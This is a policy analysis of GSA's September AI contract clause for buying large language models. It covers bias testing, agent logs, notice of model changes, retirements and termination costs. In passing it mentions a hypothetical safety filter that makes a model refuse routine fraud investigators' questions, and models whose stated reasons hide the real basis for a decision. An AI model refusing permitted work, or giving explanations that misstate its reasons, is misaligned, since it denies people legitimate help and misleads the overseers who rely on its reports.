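The administration bases its argument on the government's role as a customer. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty, as a buyer, to avoid models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. At the signing,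 Trump said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models."

The argument is sound up to a point. An agency that buys a chatbot to explain benefits is entitled to one that gets history right and doesn't lecture people. But the order names only one dogma, one that the president's opponents tend to favor. Although the words "such as" extend the rule to slant in the other direction, an official who has to enforce it knows that the White House is worried about the kind it named.

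The order required agencies to make compliance with both principles a term of their contracts. An agency that ended a contract over a violation had to charge the vendor for removing its model. The order left the details to OMB, which had to allow for technical limits and give vendors some latitude.

### OMB's guidance

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to include terms on the principles in every new solicitation or order for an LLM. They must also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, no later than when they exercise an option to extend the contract. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It expires after two years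 unless OMB extends it.

Most of the guidance concerns paperwork. An agency must ask every LLM vendor for four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the product
- tutorials or similar help for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. For sensitive uses, such as a public-facing chatbot, an agency may also request the system prompt, the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask a company that resells or adapts a model what that company added to the developer's version.

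Vought said agencies should avoid demanding model weights and expect less information from a reseller than from a developer. He also recognized that each principle matters more for some products than for others. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking is likely to be more relevant than neutrality.

The guidance is weaker on checking what vendors report. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticized it for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. A developer chooses its own bias test, runs it and sends the agency the score. Agencies can ask about the method, but the memo doesn't direct them to repeat the test. GSA's clause goes further by giving the government a right to run its own tests on the product.

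The memo may also explain why GSA hurried in March. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and GSA posted its first draft on 6 March. Vought had mentioned in a footnote that GSA was developing sample terms on AI transparency for other agencies to use.

### The principles in the two drafts

GSA copied both principles into the March draft almost word for word, including the reference to DEI. A contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its system followed them. It also had to check the system regularly against verified factual sources. If the government asked, it had to carry out OMB directives issued during the contract "to the maximum extent possible", so it would have been agreeing to follow policies that had not yet been written. An agency and a supplier could revise several parts of the clause in an individual order, but not the paragraph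 containing these terms.

GSA's March draft banned intentionally encoded partisan judgments but left out the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. The omission matters most for disclosed instructions. If a public-health contractor told its chatbot to recommend vaccination and published that instruction, the order would protect the contractor even if an official considered the instruction ideological, but the draft would not.

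In June, GSA dropped the reference to DEI but made the rest of the paragraph stricter. Kramarczyk and Robbins explained that contractors now had to ensure compliance, not just make commercial efforts towards it. GSA also listed ways a contractor might introduce a slant. As Venable quoted the draft, contractors could not "intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other configuration. The list also covered retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents for the model to use in its answer. Kramarczyk and Robbins thought the list made the ban harder to evade.

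It also made the ban harder to comply with. Every developer has to judge which sources are reliable when it selects training data. If a developer excludes a website for publishing conspiracy theories, it is making a judgment about quality, but the website's readers may well call it partisan. The word "intentionally" is little help, because the developer excluded the site on purpose.

Companies that don't build models had a different complaint. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that integrators and operators cannot "guarantee model neutrality", Will reported. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's "probabilistic" system does. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so even its developer can't predict every response. BSA considered the principles infeasible.

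These objections are persuasive against a duty to ensure neutrality, but less so against a duty to avoid adding a slant, which an integrator can meet by keeping political instructions out of its own system prompt. OMB's guidance had already distinguished what a reseller controls from what a developer controls, but GSA's draft omitted that distinction.

### What the September text requires

GSA took most of this out of the final text. According to Will, the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments is gone, and the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. What remains is close to the truth-seeking principle with a weaker verb:

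| | March draft | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | Contractor must ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideology | No encoded partisan judgments; no dogmas "such as" DEI | No embedded partisan judgments, with a list of methods | GSA removed the ban |
| Government tests | At any time, using its own benchmarks | At any time, using its own benchmarks | Automated assessments of the system in use |
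| Disclosure of benchmarks | No duty | Not in advance, and later only in limited circumstances | Unconfirmed |
| Suspension | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |

Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the LLM to answer factual questions with these priorities. The requirement applies to the contractor's conduct, so a wrong answer isn't automatically a violation. If a chatbot gives a veteran the wrong filing deadline, compliance depends on whether the contractor took sensible steps to prevent such errors, like connecting the model to the agency's current rules and testing it on common questions. GSA has set no error rate. A reseller can't design or train someone else's model, so its reasonable efforts presumably mean choosing a suitable model and configuring it properly.

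The clause's sentence on uncertainty is awkwardly worded. After describing the reasonable efforts, it adds "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In the executive order, the LLM must acknowledge uncertainty. In the clause, the grammatical subject is the contractor, and the reasonable-efforts standard doesn't seem to apply to the second "must". Read literally, the clause gives the contractor an absolute duty to acknowledge uncertainty, which makes little sense when the model is the one answering. GSA probably meant that the contractor should use reasonable efforts to configure the model to do it. But LLMs often state false things confidently, so a contractor would want that reading confirmed before a dispute.

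GSA also dropped the word "truthful" from the duty and shortened "historical accuracy" to "accuracy". Neither change is likely to matter much, since an answer that prioritizes accuracy will usually be truthful.

The clause still refers to the "unbiased AI principles" in one place. Contractors must provide documentation and testing methods tied to them if the government asks, Will reported, although GSA deleted the list of principles. A contractor would have to look them up in the executive order. A request might cover the same items as in the March draft, which listed known biases, including commercial ones such as advertising and endorsements, and the methods the contractor used to find violations. The draft also limited requests to existing commercial documentation, so a contractor would not have had to write new reports. If that limit is still there, a developer can mostly comply by sending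 the agency its model card and published test results.

Agencies may still bring back the neutrality principle through individual orders. OMB's memo requires them to include terms "addressing compliance" with both principles whenever they buy an LLM, and GSA can't waive that. The memo's wording is loose enough that an agency could argue the documentation request satisfies it. A more cautious agency could add its own neutrality term to an order, giving the supplier much the same duty that GSA removed from the clause.

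### Testing the system in use

Paragraph (j) lets the government test the LLM. According to Will, the government may run automated assessments of its safety, truthfulness and bias, look for unsolicited ideological content and assess unspecified "other factors". In an automated assessment, a program sends the system hundreds or thousands of prompts and scores the answers, often using another LLM as the grader. Since the government chooses the other factors, the list doesn't really limit what it can test.

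Zava explains that the tests apply to the product as the supplier has deployed and configured it for government users. This is sensible because a developer's published scores describe only the model, while an agency's chatbot also has a system prompt, filters and a collection of documents, any of which can change the answers. Zava warns buyers against accepting a demonstration on a separate connection to the model, because it wouldn't show how the real service behaves.

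Testing the whole product also makes it harder to assign blame. If the agency's administrator has told the chatbot to emphasize the administration's achievements, a slanted answer may result from that instruction rather than from anything the supplier did. The agency would need to repeat the test without its own instructions to find out.

The March draft required contractors to provide tools and interfaces for these tests. The September version requires them to make "best efforts" to do so, according to Zava. The change helps resellers, which can't build an interface into a developer's product. But it can leave the government without access where it most needs it. If a developer offers only a chat window and refuses to add a way to run prompts in bulk, a reseller that asked for one has still complied. Zava suggests that buyers try the testing route during a pilot, before they depend on the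 product.

Testing can run into practical problems even when the supplier is willing. A safety test may include requests for help with a crime, which may lead the supplier's filters to lock the account. Running thousands of prompts also costs money if the supplier charges by use, and it is unclear who pays. The agency should keep its own copy of the test because suppliers can withdraw testing tools. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, which customers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

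### Whether the government must disclose its benchmarks

Under the March draft, the government had "no obligation" to disclose its test data or methods, but it could share the results with a contractor to help it fix problems. The June draft kept the tests secret in advance and required disclosure afterwards only in limited circumstances, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins. It is unconfirmed whether the September text contains the same exception. Neither Will nor Zava describes a duty to disclose, so a supplier should assume that it may receive a poor score without seeing the test questions, and check GSA's memo for any right to see them later.

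The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers who know them can train a model to answer them well without improving it otherwise. However, a supplier that hosts the model receives every test prompt on its own servers, so the government can't hide the questions from it entirely. The data rules provide some protection, because test prompts are Data Inputs, which the supplier may not use to improve its general models. The March draft also declared the benchmarks to be Government Data.

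Secrecy is harder to justify once the government acts on a test result, because a supplier that has seen only its score can't fix a bias or object to an unfair question. The government could reduce this problem by releasing its scoring rules and a sample of failed answers while withholding the rest of the questions.

### Suspension at any time

Both drafts let the government suspend use of a system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". That wording implied that there had to be a problem and that the suspension would end when the supplier fixed it. The September text lets the government suspend use "at any time". As Will reports it, the sentence doesn't require a failed test, a reason or an end date.

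This is plainly better in a security emergency, because an agency that suspects a chatbot of leaking personal data should be able to turn it off before it can prove anything. The power is also less new than it looks, since the government can generally end a commercial contract for its own convenience. But if it does, it has to settle what it owes the supplier and find a replacement. Suspension is quicker and easier to reverse, which makes it more useful as a threat.

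How much a suspension costs the supplier depends on the price terms. If the agency pays by use, the revenue stops immediately. With an annual subscription, the agency may already have paid, or may argue that it owes nothing for the months when it couldn't use the product. Suppliers would be wise to settle this in the order, especially since they must report a material increase in bias within seven days, and such a report would give the agency grounds for a suspension.

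### The dispute over "unsolicited ideological content"

Civil-society groups had objected to the politics of the clause from the start. In comments on the March draft, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and other groups described the clause as one of the administration's efforts to "weaponize the federal procurement process" and influence what AI companies build (EFF, 2026). They cited the executive order and the government-wide ban on Anthropic's products. In another letter that summer, the foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups named the unbiased AI principles as one of their main concerns.

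Tillipman responded to the September text with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". She also recognized that the executive order limits what GSA can change while it remains in force.

Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias, which she called a "significant problem" in various models, but objected to putting it in the same sentence as unsolicited ideological content. "Ideological content could mean very different things to different people," she said. She worried that officials could label a view ideological and then refuse to work with the company whose model expressed it.

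"Unsolicited" seems to limit the phrase to content the user didn't ask for, so a persuasive essay written on request shouldn't count. If an analyst asks for a table of unemployment figures and the chatbot adds a paragraph attacking the president's economic policy, most people would call that paragraph both unsolicited and ideological.

Other cases are much harder. Suppose an agency asks a chatbot to assess flood risk at a coastal warehouse over the next 40 years, and the answer mentions, unprompted, that climate change is raising sea levels. A scientist would expect an accurate answer to include this, and the contractor has a duty to give priority to scientific inquiry. An official who regards climate science as political could still score the answer as unsolicited ideological content. The contractor would then do badly on the government's test despite having met its duty on accuracy.

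McSherry's objection is therefore strong, but the September text makes the consequences less serious. Under the June draft, such an official could have accused the contractor of breaking a ban on ideological judgments. The September text has no such ban, and a low score alone does not violate the clause. The official would have to rely mainly on suspension or the threat of it.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology reached a similar view. He expected the "really scaled-back version" to do significantly less harm and leave less opportunity for "political weaponization". But he pointed out that even accuracy and objectivity could be "broadly interpreted" by an administration with an agenda, leaving "a little bit of room" for an official to pressure a vendor. That seems right, and the pressure would also be hard to see from outside, because a supplier that quietly changes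 its model to keep an agency's business has no decision to challenge in court.

A company could also change its model for everyone, since satisfying the agency's test in its main product might be cheaper than maintaining a separate version for the government. The administration would consider that a benefit, since Trump invited all American companies to join the government in rejecting what he called "poisonous Marxism", Axios reported. But that outcome would be hard to reconcile with the order's stated reluctance to regulate the private market.

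### How far a test can settle the matter

A reliable measure of political bias would make much of this dispute easier to resolve. Researchers have several measures, but they don't all produce the same results.

OMB's guidance mentions testing with prompt pairs. The tester writes two requests that differ only in political direction, such as one for a memo defending a carbon tax and one for a memo attacking it. A model is even-handed if it helps equally with both, and fails if it writes four careful paragraphs for one side but a short, reluctant answer for the other.

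Anthropic used this method in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. The share of even-handed results was 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Claude models, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. To check how much the results depended on the grader, Anthropic also used GPT-5 as a grader. It agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual cases, while human graders agreed with one another on 85%.

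For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge the political slant of answers that 24 models gave to 30 policy questions. For 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies in the study, and Democrats in those of seven. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant.

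An official relying on the first study would conclude that most leading models of 2025 were close to even-handed, while one relying on the second would conclude that they leaned left. The studies covered different versions of the models, which may explain part of the gap, but they also measured different things. A model can write equally good memos for and against a carbon tax and still sound left-leaning when asked directly whether the tax is a good idea. The executive order's neutrality principle could plausibly refer to either behavior, and the clause doesn't specify which the government will test.

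Prompt pairs make sense when both sides of a question have a reasonable case. If one side is wrong, treating them equally makes the model less accurate. For example, a test that rewards a model for defending and attacking the safety of a common vaccine equally strongly would conflict with the contractor's duty on accuracy. Someone therefore has to make a political decision, before the test begins, about which questions are open to legitimate disagreement.

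Small differences in scores also mean little. If a model handles 94% of all possible pairs evenly and an agency tests it on 100 of them, chance alone could easily produce a score from 89% to 99%. With 1,350 pairs, the range would shrink to roughly 93% to 95% if the pairs were independent. Several pairs share each topic, so they aren't fully independent and the true range is wider. These ranges also leave out the effect of changing the grader, which altered the verdict in 8% of cases in Anthropic's check.

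Testing is still useful despite these problems. The gap between Llama 4 and the leading models is far too large to be explained by chance or by the choice between two similar graders. An agency can also learn a lot from a narrow test built around its own work. For example, a benefits office could ask its chatbot the same eligibility question on behalf of a union organizer and a gun-shop owner, and check whether the answers differ in substance. The benefit rules determine the correct answer, so the grader doesn't have to make a political judgment.

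Tests of that kind are a much better basis for suspending a product than a general score for ideology. For broader political questions, an agency's result would be more defensible if it set the passing score beforehand, used graders with different political views and kept the answers that failed. The clause, as Will and Zava describe it, requires none of these steps.

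## Records of what an AI system did, and notice when a model changes

An agency can learn from a poor test score that its AI system makes mistakes, but it needs a record of what the system did to trace a particular mistake. Test scores also go out of date when the supplier changes the model. Paragraph (f) of GSA's clause covers records, and paragraph (i) covers model changes.

### What paragraph (f) requires

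Paragraph (f) matters most for agentic systems, which may take dozens of steps before they produce an answer. According to Zava, the supplier must provide a summary of:

- the intermediate actions the system recorded
- its model routing decisions, meaning which of several models handled a request
- the sources it retrieved
- any access by human reviewers

The agency must be able to fetch the summary through a documented API, an interface that lets other software request data. The supplier must also include an audit trail for administrators.

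For example, an agency might use an AI agent to check invoices. A small, cheap model reads each invoice and passes the difficult ones to a larger model. The larger model searches the agency's contract files, opens two documents and drafts a letter disputing a charge of $18,000. Later, one of the supplier's engineers opens the session to investigate an error. The summary should show the agency which model wrote the letter, which documents it opened and that the engineer opened the session. If the letter is wrong and one of the documents was an expired version of the contract, that document probably caused the mistake.

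GSA's March draft also required an "accompanying rationale" for each routing decision, and direct links to sources with relevant excerpts. It made no allowance for systems that didn't record their steps. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to the June version of the requirement because integrators can't compel developers to disclose the intermediate steps.

The September duty covers only functions that the system both performs and records. This is fairer to integrators, but it lets a supplier reduce its duty by recording less. If a product keeps no record of its searches, for example, the supplier need not summarize them. Most suppliers need logs to fix faults, so few will record nothing, but an agency would be wise to specify in the order which steps the system must record and how long the supplier must keep the records.

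### Why a record of steps doesn't explain an answer

GSA states in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, so even a clear and sensible explanation can be unfaithful.

In the invoice example, ordinary software can log that the model opened two documents, and that log is about as reliable as any other computer record. But it doesn't show whether anything in the documents affected the decision. The model may also give a reason, for example that the charge exceeds the contract rate. It generates that reason the same way it generates the rest of its output, though, and the decision might have depended on the vendor's name instead.

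Researchers used to test whether a model's explanations reflected its real criteria by planting a misleading hint in a question and seeing whether the model admitted to using it. The method stopped working as models learned to ignore the hints, and Anthropic retired its version of the measure with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs, as it should if the explanation is accurate. It found that explanations improved predictions for every model evaluated, and that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer can't get.

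This is more favorable to stated reasoning than GSA's disclaimer might suggest, but it doesn't contradict the disclaimer, because an explanation can improve predictions and still omit something important. For example, someone who reads that the model objects to charges above the contract rate will correctly predict most of its decisions, but may not expect it to dispute an ordinary charge from one vendor.

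The agency can run a similar check itself. It could resubmit the invoice with a different vendor name, and then with the original name and a lower charge. If changing the name reverses the decision and lowering the charge doesn't, the stated reason was wrong or at least incomplete. The agency should submit each version several times, because the model's answers may vary. For decisions about people's money or rights, this check is much better evidence than the summary.

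The disclaimer also protects suppliers, since an agency can't easily complain that a summary failed to show the model's reasoning. But it shouldn't excuse a supplier for factual errors in the log, such as listing two documents when the system opened five.

### Trade secrets and missing features

Some of these records could help a competitor. For example, a supplier's routing rules determine when its product uses an expensive model, and a rival that saw enough routing decisions might work out how the supplier keeps its costs down.

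Under the March draft, an agency could ask for documents on a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", and for anything else it needed to monitor performance and risk. The government promised to keep confidential documents private unless the law required disclosure, but the draft had no exception for trade secrets. GSA added one in June, according to Crowell & Moring. The exception has not been confirmed in the September text, so a supplier should check GSA's memo before relying on it.

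If the exception has survived, the parties may disagree about what it covers. A company can plausibly call almost any unpublished detail of its product a trade secret, including details an agency needs to investigate a bad decision. One compromise would be to let a few agency officials read the document without keeping a copy. The exception probably would not apply to paragraph (f), because Crowell & Moring describe it as an exception to the documentation duties, and a log of what the system did isn't usually considered documentation.

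Other suppliers will be willing to share information but won't yet have a working feature for doing so. Zava explains that if a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the clause allows "best-effort development and an interim means". For example, a supplier with no suitable API might email the agency a file of logs every week while it builds one.

The allowance is sensible, since a strict rule could exclude good products over a missing export function. But Zava mentions no deadline, and without one the interim arrangement could last for the whole contract. For a reseller, best efforts may again mean just asking the developer. Zava recommends fetching one summary during a pilot and checking what is missing. The agency could then write a delivery date for the missing parts into the order.

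### Notice within seven days

A supplier must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying certain harmful changes. Will quotes the September text as covering a "material change that materially increases" output bias. The text also covers changes that weaken safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, make the system's answers less truthful, or worsen its performance. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any negative effects the supplier found.

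The notice comes after the change, possibly long after, because the seven-day deadline runs from when the supplier identifies the problem. If a developer updates a model on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that it has become less accurate, a notice on 27 March is on time. By then the agency has relied on the worse model for 26 days. A supplier that seldom tests its product will also find fewer problems to report.

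The March draft also required contractors to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes to what they had disclosed about the AI systems they used. This would arguably have covered replacing one model with another. Neither Will nor Zava describes such a duty in the September text.

It is also unclear whose measure of performance counts. A new version may write better code and score higher on the developer's tests while getting worse at explaining the benefit rules an agency cares about. The developer would see an improvement and send no notice. Similarly, if a stricter safety filter makes the model refuse routine questions from fraud investigators, the guardrails have become stronger, so the supplier would have to report the change only if it regarded the refusals as worse performance.

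### Time to test a replacement

GSA requires a supplier that discontinues or replaces a model to use reasonable efforts to give the agency advance access to the successor and its documentation, alongside the old model, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency can then send both models the same questions and compare the answers. Zava suggests also comparing failed tasks, speed and the cost of each completed task.

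These periods appeared in the March draft and, according to a summary by the law firm PilieroMazza, were still in the June draft, so GSA kept them through two rewrites that changed most of the terms around them. The published accounts don't define "major" and "minor". Developers choose their own version numbers, so one could release a very different model as version 5.1 and claim that 15 days' notice was enough.

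The agency gets time to evaluate the successor but, going by Zava's description of the paragraph, has no right to reject it and keep the old model. If the successor does badly, the agency has to adjust its instructions, find another product or accept worse results. An agency that hosts an open-weight model avoids this problem because it can keep running its copy.

The rule is weaker when another company controls the model's retirement, which is the case whenever a reseller sells a developer's hosted model. The reseller must tell the agency within five business days of receiving the developer's notice. It must also make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available, but this duty doesn't seem to include a minimum testing period. If the successor comes out a week before the old model is retired, the reseller can comply and still leave the agency only a week to test it.

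### The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Zava, citing Anthropic's list of model retirements, reports that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the model on 30 November. Anthropic recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement.

Suppose an agency was using Sonnet 4.5 through a reseller, the contract already contained GSA's clause, and the reseller received Anthropic's notice the same day. GSA had issued the clause two days earlier, so there was barely time for a contract to include it.

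| Date (2026) | Event | Days until retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 30 September | Anthropic notifies the reseller | 61 |
| Wednesday 7 October | Last day for the reseller to tell the agency | 54 |
| Saturday 31 October | Last day to begin a 30-day comparison | 30 |
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic retires the model | 0 |

Even if the reseller waits until the last day, the agency has 54 days, provided it can use Sonnet 5.5 immediately. It could spend the first 24 preparing test questions and still compare the models for 30. That schedule is comfortable for a chatbot that answers staff questions but much tighter for an agent that works inside several agency systems, because a 30-day comparison starting on 31 October would end on the day the old model becomes unavailable, leaving no time to fix any problems.

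The agency had ample time in this example because Anthropic gave 61 days of notice, which GSA's clause did not require of Anthropic. If Anthropic had given 20 days, the reseller could still have taken its five business days, leaving the agency about 13 days.

Extra companies in the supply chain delay the notice further. If Anthropic notified a cloud company, which then notified the reseller, and each took five business days to pass the message on, the agency would hear on 15 October, allowing for the Columbus Day holiday, and would have 46 days left.

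The timing rule also works badly for new contracts. An agency that signed on 19 October, when use of the clause became mandatory, would have had 42 days before the retirement. Its reseller had received Anthropic's notice almost three weeks earlier, before it owed this agency anything, so it is unclear whether the five-day duty would ever have applied. An agency that chose Sonnet 4.5 on 27 October, the day GSA announced the expanded agreement for Claude models that Wilkinson reported, could have had the same problem, with 34 days before the retirement. Buyers should therefore ask for a list of pending retirements before they sign.

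### Changes that nobody announces

Customers will probably notice when a developer retires a model. But a developer that hosts a model can also change its filters, hidden instructions or rules for routing requests without changing the product's name. Customers may then notice only that the answers seem different.

The developer is in the best position to know when a model has changed. If it loosens a filter on purpose, it has identified that change immediately, though it may not know about side effects until it tests for them. A developer that has accepted the clause as a subcontractor should have to report what it finds. But if it takes seven days to tell the reseller, and the reseller's own seven days start only then, the agency may wait two weeks.

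A reseller whose developer hasn't accepted the clause may never hear about a model change. BSA objected to the June draft on the grounds that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to the companies that build the models, and Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins pointed out that a prime contractor may have no contract with the AI provider it is responsible for. The September text narrowed flowdown but gave resellers no new power over developers. The seven days begin when someone identifies a change, so a reseller that sees only the model's answers could go years without knowing of a change to report.

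That leaves the agency to notice changes itself. The routing records under paragraph (f) could help, because a log that names the exact model version behind each answer would show when the model was swapped. But it wouldn't show a new filter or a rewritten system prompt, and it comes from the supplier. A more dependable method is to use the government's right to run its own tests, asking the system the same questions every week and looking for a shift in the answers.

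Regular testing can catch a large change quickly, but small changes are harder to distinguish from random variation. Reusing the same questions removes some of that variation, though the results cover only the tasks the agency thought to test. The agency also needs results from before the change for comparison, so it should start testing when the product arrives.

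## Entry into contracts, violations and the cost of compliance

An agency can demand logs, test access and notice of model changes only if the clause is in its contract. GSA is adding the clause in stages, so two agencies may buy the same chatbot this winter on different terms. The way GSA adds the clause also affects a supplier's opportunity to negotiate or change its price beforehand.

### New solicitations and existing contracts

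Since 19 October, GSA's contracting officers have had to include the clause in new solicitations for LLM products. Under the conventions in the July version of Koses's memo, they may also add it to solicitations that were already open on that date, as long as the award comes on or after the effective date. A company that priced a chatbot in September could find the clause in a contract awarded in December. It should ask to revise its bid, which probably left out the cost of keeping deletion records and running an old model alongside its successor.

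Officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, but the standard terms for commercial purchases require both parties to agree in writing to any change. A supplier can therefore refuse, or ask for a higher price in return.

Koses's memo covers everything GSA's contracting offices buy, including products for GSA's own staff. According to Alston & Bird, GSA intended the June draft for the Schedule, its Governmentwide Acquisition Contracts and OASIS+. Departments that order through those contracts, including the Defense Department, therefore buy on GSA's terms. Contracts that a department awards on its own don't contain the clause unless the department adds it.

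GSA's March draft defined "Government" as any entity that two sections of federal law allow to buy through GSA. Those sections let state and local governments buy information technology from the Schedule, so the draft would have treated a city's prompts as Government Data. It is unconfirmed whether the September text keeps this definition, so a city that wants the protection would be safer writing it into its own order.

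### Refresh 34 and the Schedule

GSA changes the Schedule in two steps. A refresh updates the standing solicitation for new suppliers, and a mass modification then offers the changes to companies that already hold contracts. There were more than 14,000 such contracts in late 2025, according to Wiley's *GSA Announces Plans to Incorporate the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. Most of those suppliers don't sell LLMs, so the clause won't apply to them. But a company selling document software could accept the modification along with a batch of routine edits and not notice that it has taken on new duties for its writing assistant.

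GSA previewed Refresh 34 on 5 October, days after it released a delayed Refresh 33, according to the law firm Covington's blog, *Inside Government Contracts*. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gave 6 November as the planned date for issuing Refresh 34, with a webinar on 26 October. Whether GSA issued it on time is unconfirmed. Schedule contractors can check their contract files for the modification.

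The deadline for accepting the modification is also unconfirmed, but earlier refreshes suggest 60 or 90 days. Contractors had 90 days to accept Refresh 30, according to Price Reporter's *GSA MAS Refresh 30 Is Live*, a guide for Schedule contractors. For Refresh 31, GSA planned to allow 90 days for a new duty to report sales data and 60 for other changes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA proposes sweeping changes to Multiple Award Schedule program* (2026). Ramsden and Loring expected 60 days for the AI clause. If GSA sent the modification on 6 November, the deadline would be 5 January 2027 under a 60-day limit or 4 February under a 90-day limit.

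A contractor that refuses Refresh 30 probably can't stay on the old terms for long. Price Reporter described acceptance as mandatory and warned that the contracting officer might not review a company's other modifications if the company delays. This would hurt an AI company quickly, because it needs a modification to add a new model to its price list. GSA could also decline to extend the contract, and Schedule contracts have traditionally let either side cancel on 30 days' notice.

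The law firm Bradley (2026) advised companies to negotiate before signing. The March draft let the parties revise some terms on data and intellectual property, and Bradley thought a company that signed without checking for conflicts had probably given up its chance to revise them. That may be a little too strict, since the draft also allowed some changes in individual orders, but a supplier has more bargaining power before it signs. Companies should check whether the September text still allows either kind of revision.

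### From a violation to termination

Suppose a reseller supplies a hosted chatbot under a $2 million order and learns that the developer has trained its general models on the agency's prompts. This is clearly a material violation, so the reseller must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. Wiley mentions no allowance for weekends, so a reseller that finds out at 5 p.m. on a Friday should assume it has until 5 p.m. on Monday.

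Wiley doesn't specify when the reporting period begins. Defense contractors have a similar 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents, which runs from discovery. That would be the sensible reading here too, since a reseller can't report a violation it doesn't know about. To avoid delays, the reseller could require the developer to report violations to it within 24 hours.

The officer may then ask for proof of compliance. The reseller can supply its flowdown terms, its vetting records and the developer's attestation. In this case the documents would show that the reseller checked its supplier and that the developer broke its promise. They wouldn't necessarily excuse the reseller, because as the prime contractor it remains responsible for implementing the clause. The agency can suspend use of the chatbot in the meantime.

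GSA's June draft required the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring. It is unconfirmed whether the September text keeps that step. Suppliers may get a chance to fix problems anyway, because the FAR has long told officers to send a "cure notice" before ending a commercial contract for any reason other than late delivery. The July 2025 executive order also provides for a reasonable time to fix the problem before an agency charges a vendor the cost of removing its model.

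A cure period helps most with paperwork problems. A reseller can add a missing term to a subcontract in a few days. The developer in the example can stop using new prompts, but it can't easily remove the old ones from a model it has already trained.

If the agency isn't satisfied, it can terminate the contract for cause. When the government ends a contract for its own convenience, it pays for the work done and some of the supplier's costs of stopping. After a termination for cause, the supplier isn't paid for the costs of stopping and may owe damages. The termination also goes on the supplier's record, which other agencies check before awarding contracts. If a court later decides that the government didn't have sufficient cause, the court treats the termination as one for convenience.

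Under the July version of Koses's memo, GSA staff refer serious contract improprieties to an official who can debar the company. Debarment generally shuts a company out of new federal contracts, so for one that depends on government work, it could cost far more than losing one order. The company has 30 calendar days to respond to a proposed debarment. Staff refer possible fraud to GSA's inspector general.

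### The cap on decommissioning costs

After a termination, the agency has to disconnect the chatbot from its systems and move its data elsewhere. Sheppard Mullin explained that the March draft made contractors liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" if the government ended a contract over the unbiased AI principles. GSA added a cap in June. According to Will, the cap in the September text is 25% of the affected task or delivery order. Will says it applies after a for-cause termination and doesn't mention the unbiased AI principles, which suggests that a supplier may also have to pay these costs after a data violation.

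In the example, the reseller owes the cost of decommissioning up to $500,000, which is 25% of the $2 million order. If decommissioning costs $350,000, the reseller owes $350,000. If it costs $800,000, the reseller owes $500,000 and the agency pays the remaining $300,000.

That is still a large sum for a reseller. If it keeps 3% of the order as its margin, it earns $60,000 and could owe more than eight times that. It should therefore ask the developer to cover any decommissioning costs that result from the developer's violation, though a large developer may refuse.

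The cap is harder to calculate when an agency pays by use. Wilkinson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have moved to such pricing in their OneGov agreements. An agency might end a contract after spending only $300,000 on an order with a $2 million ceiling. Will's account doesn't specify which figure to use in calculating the cap.

| Order | Most the supplier would owe |
|---|---|
| Fixed price of $2 million | $500,000 |
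| $2 million ceiling and $300,000 spent, if the ceiling counts | $500,000 |
| $2 million ceiling and $300,000 spent, if spending counts | $75,000 |
| A product sold for $0.47 per agency | About 12 cents |

The $0.47 in the last row is Google's promotional price to each agency for Gemini in October. An agency may rely as heavily on a nearly free product as on one bought at full price, but a cap based on price would leave the agency to pay almost the whole cost of removal. The parties can avoid both problems by agreeing on a dollar figure in the order, if the clause allows it.

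### Attestations and the False Claims Act

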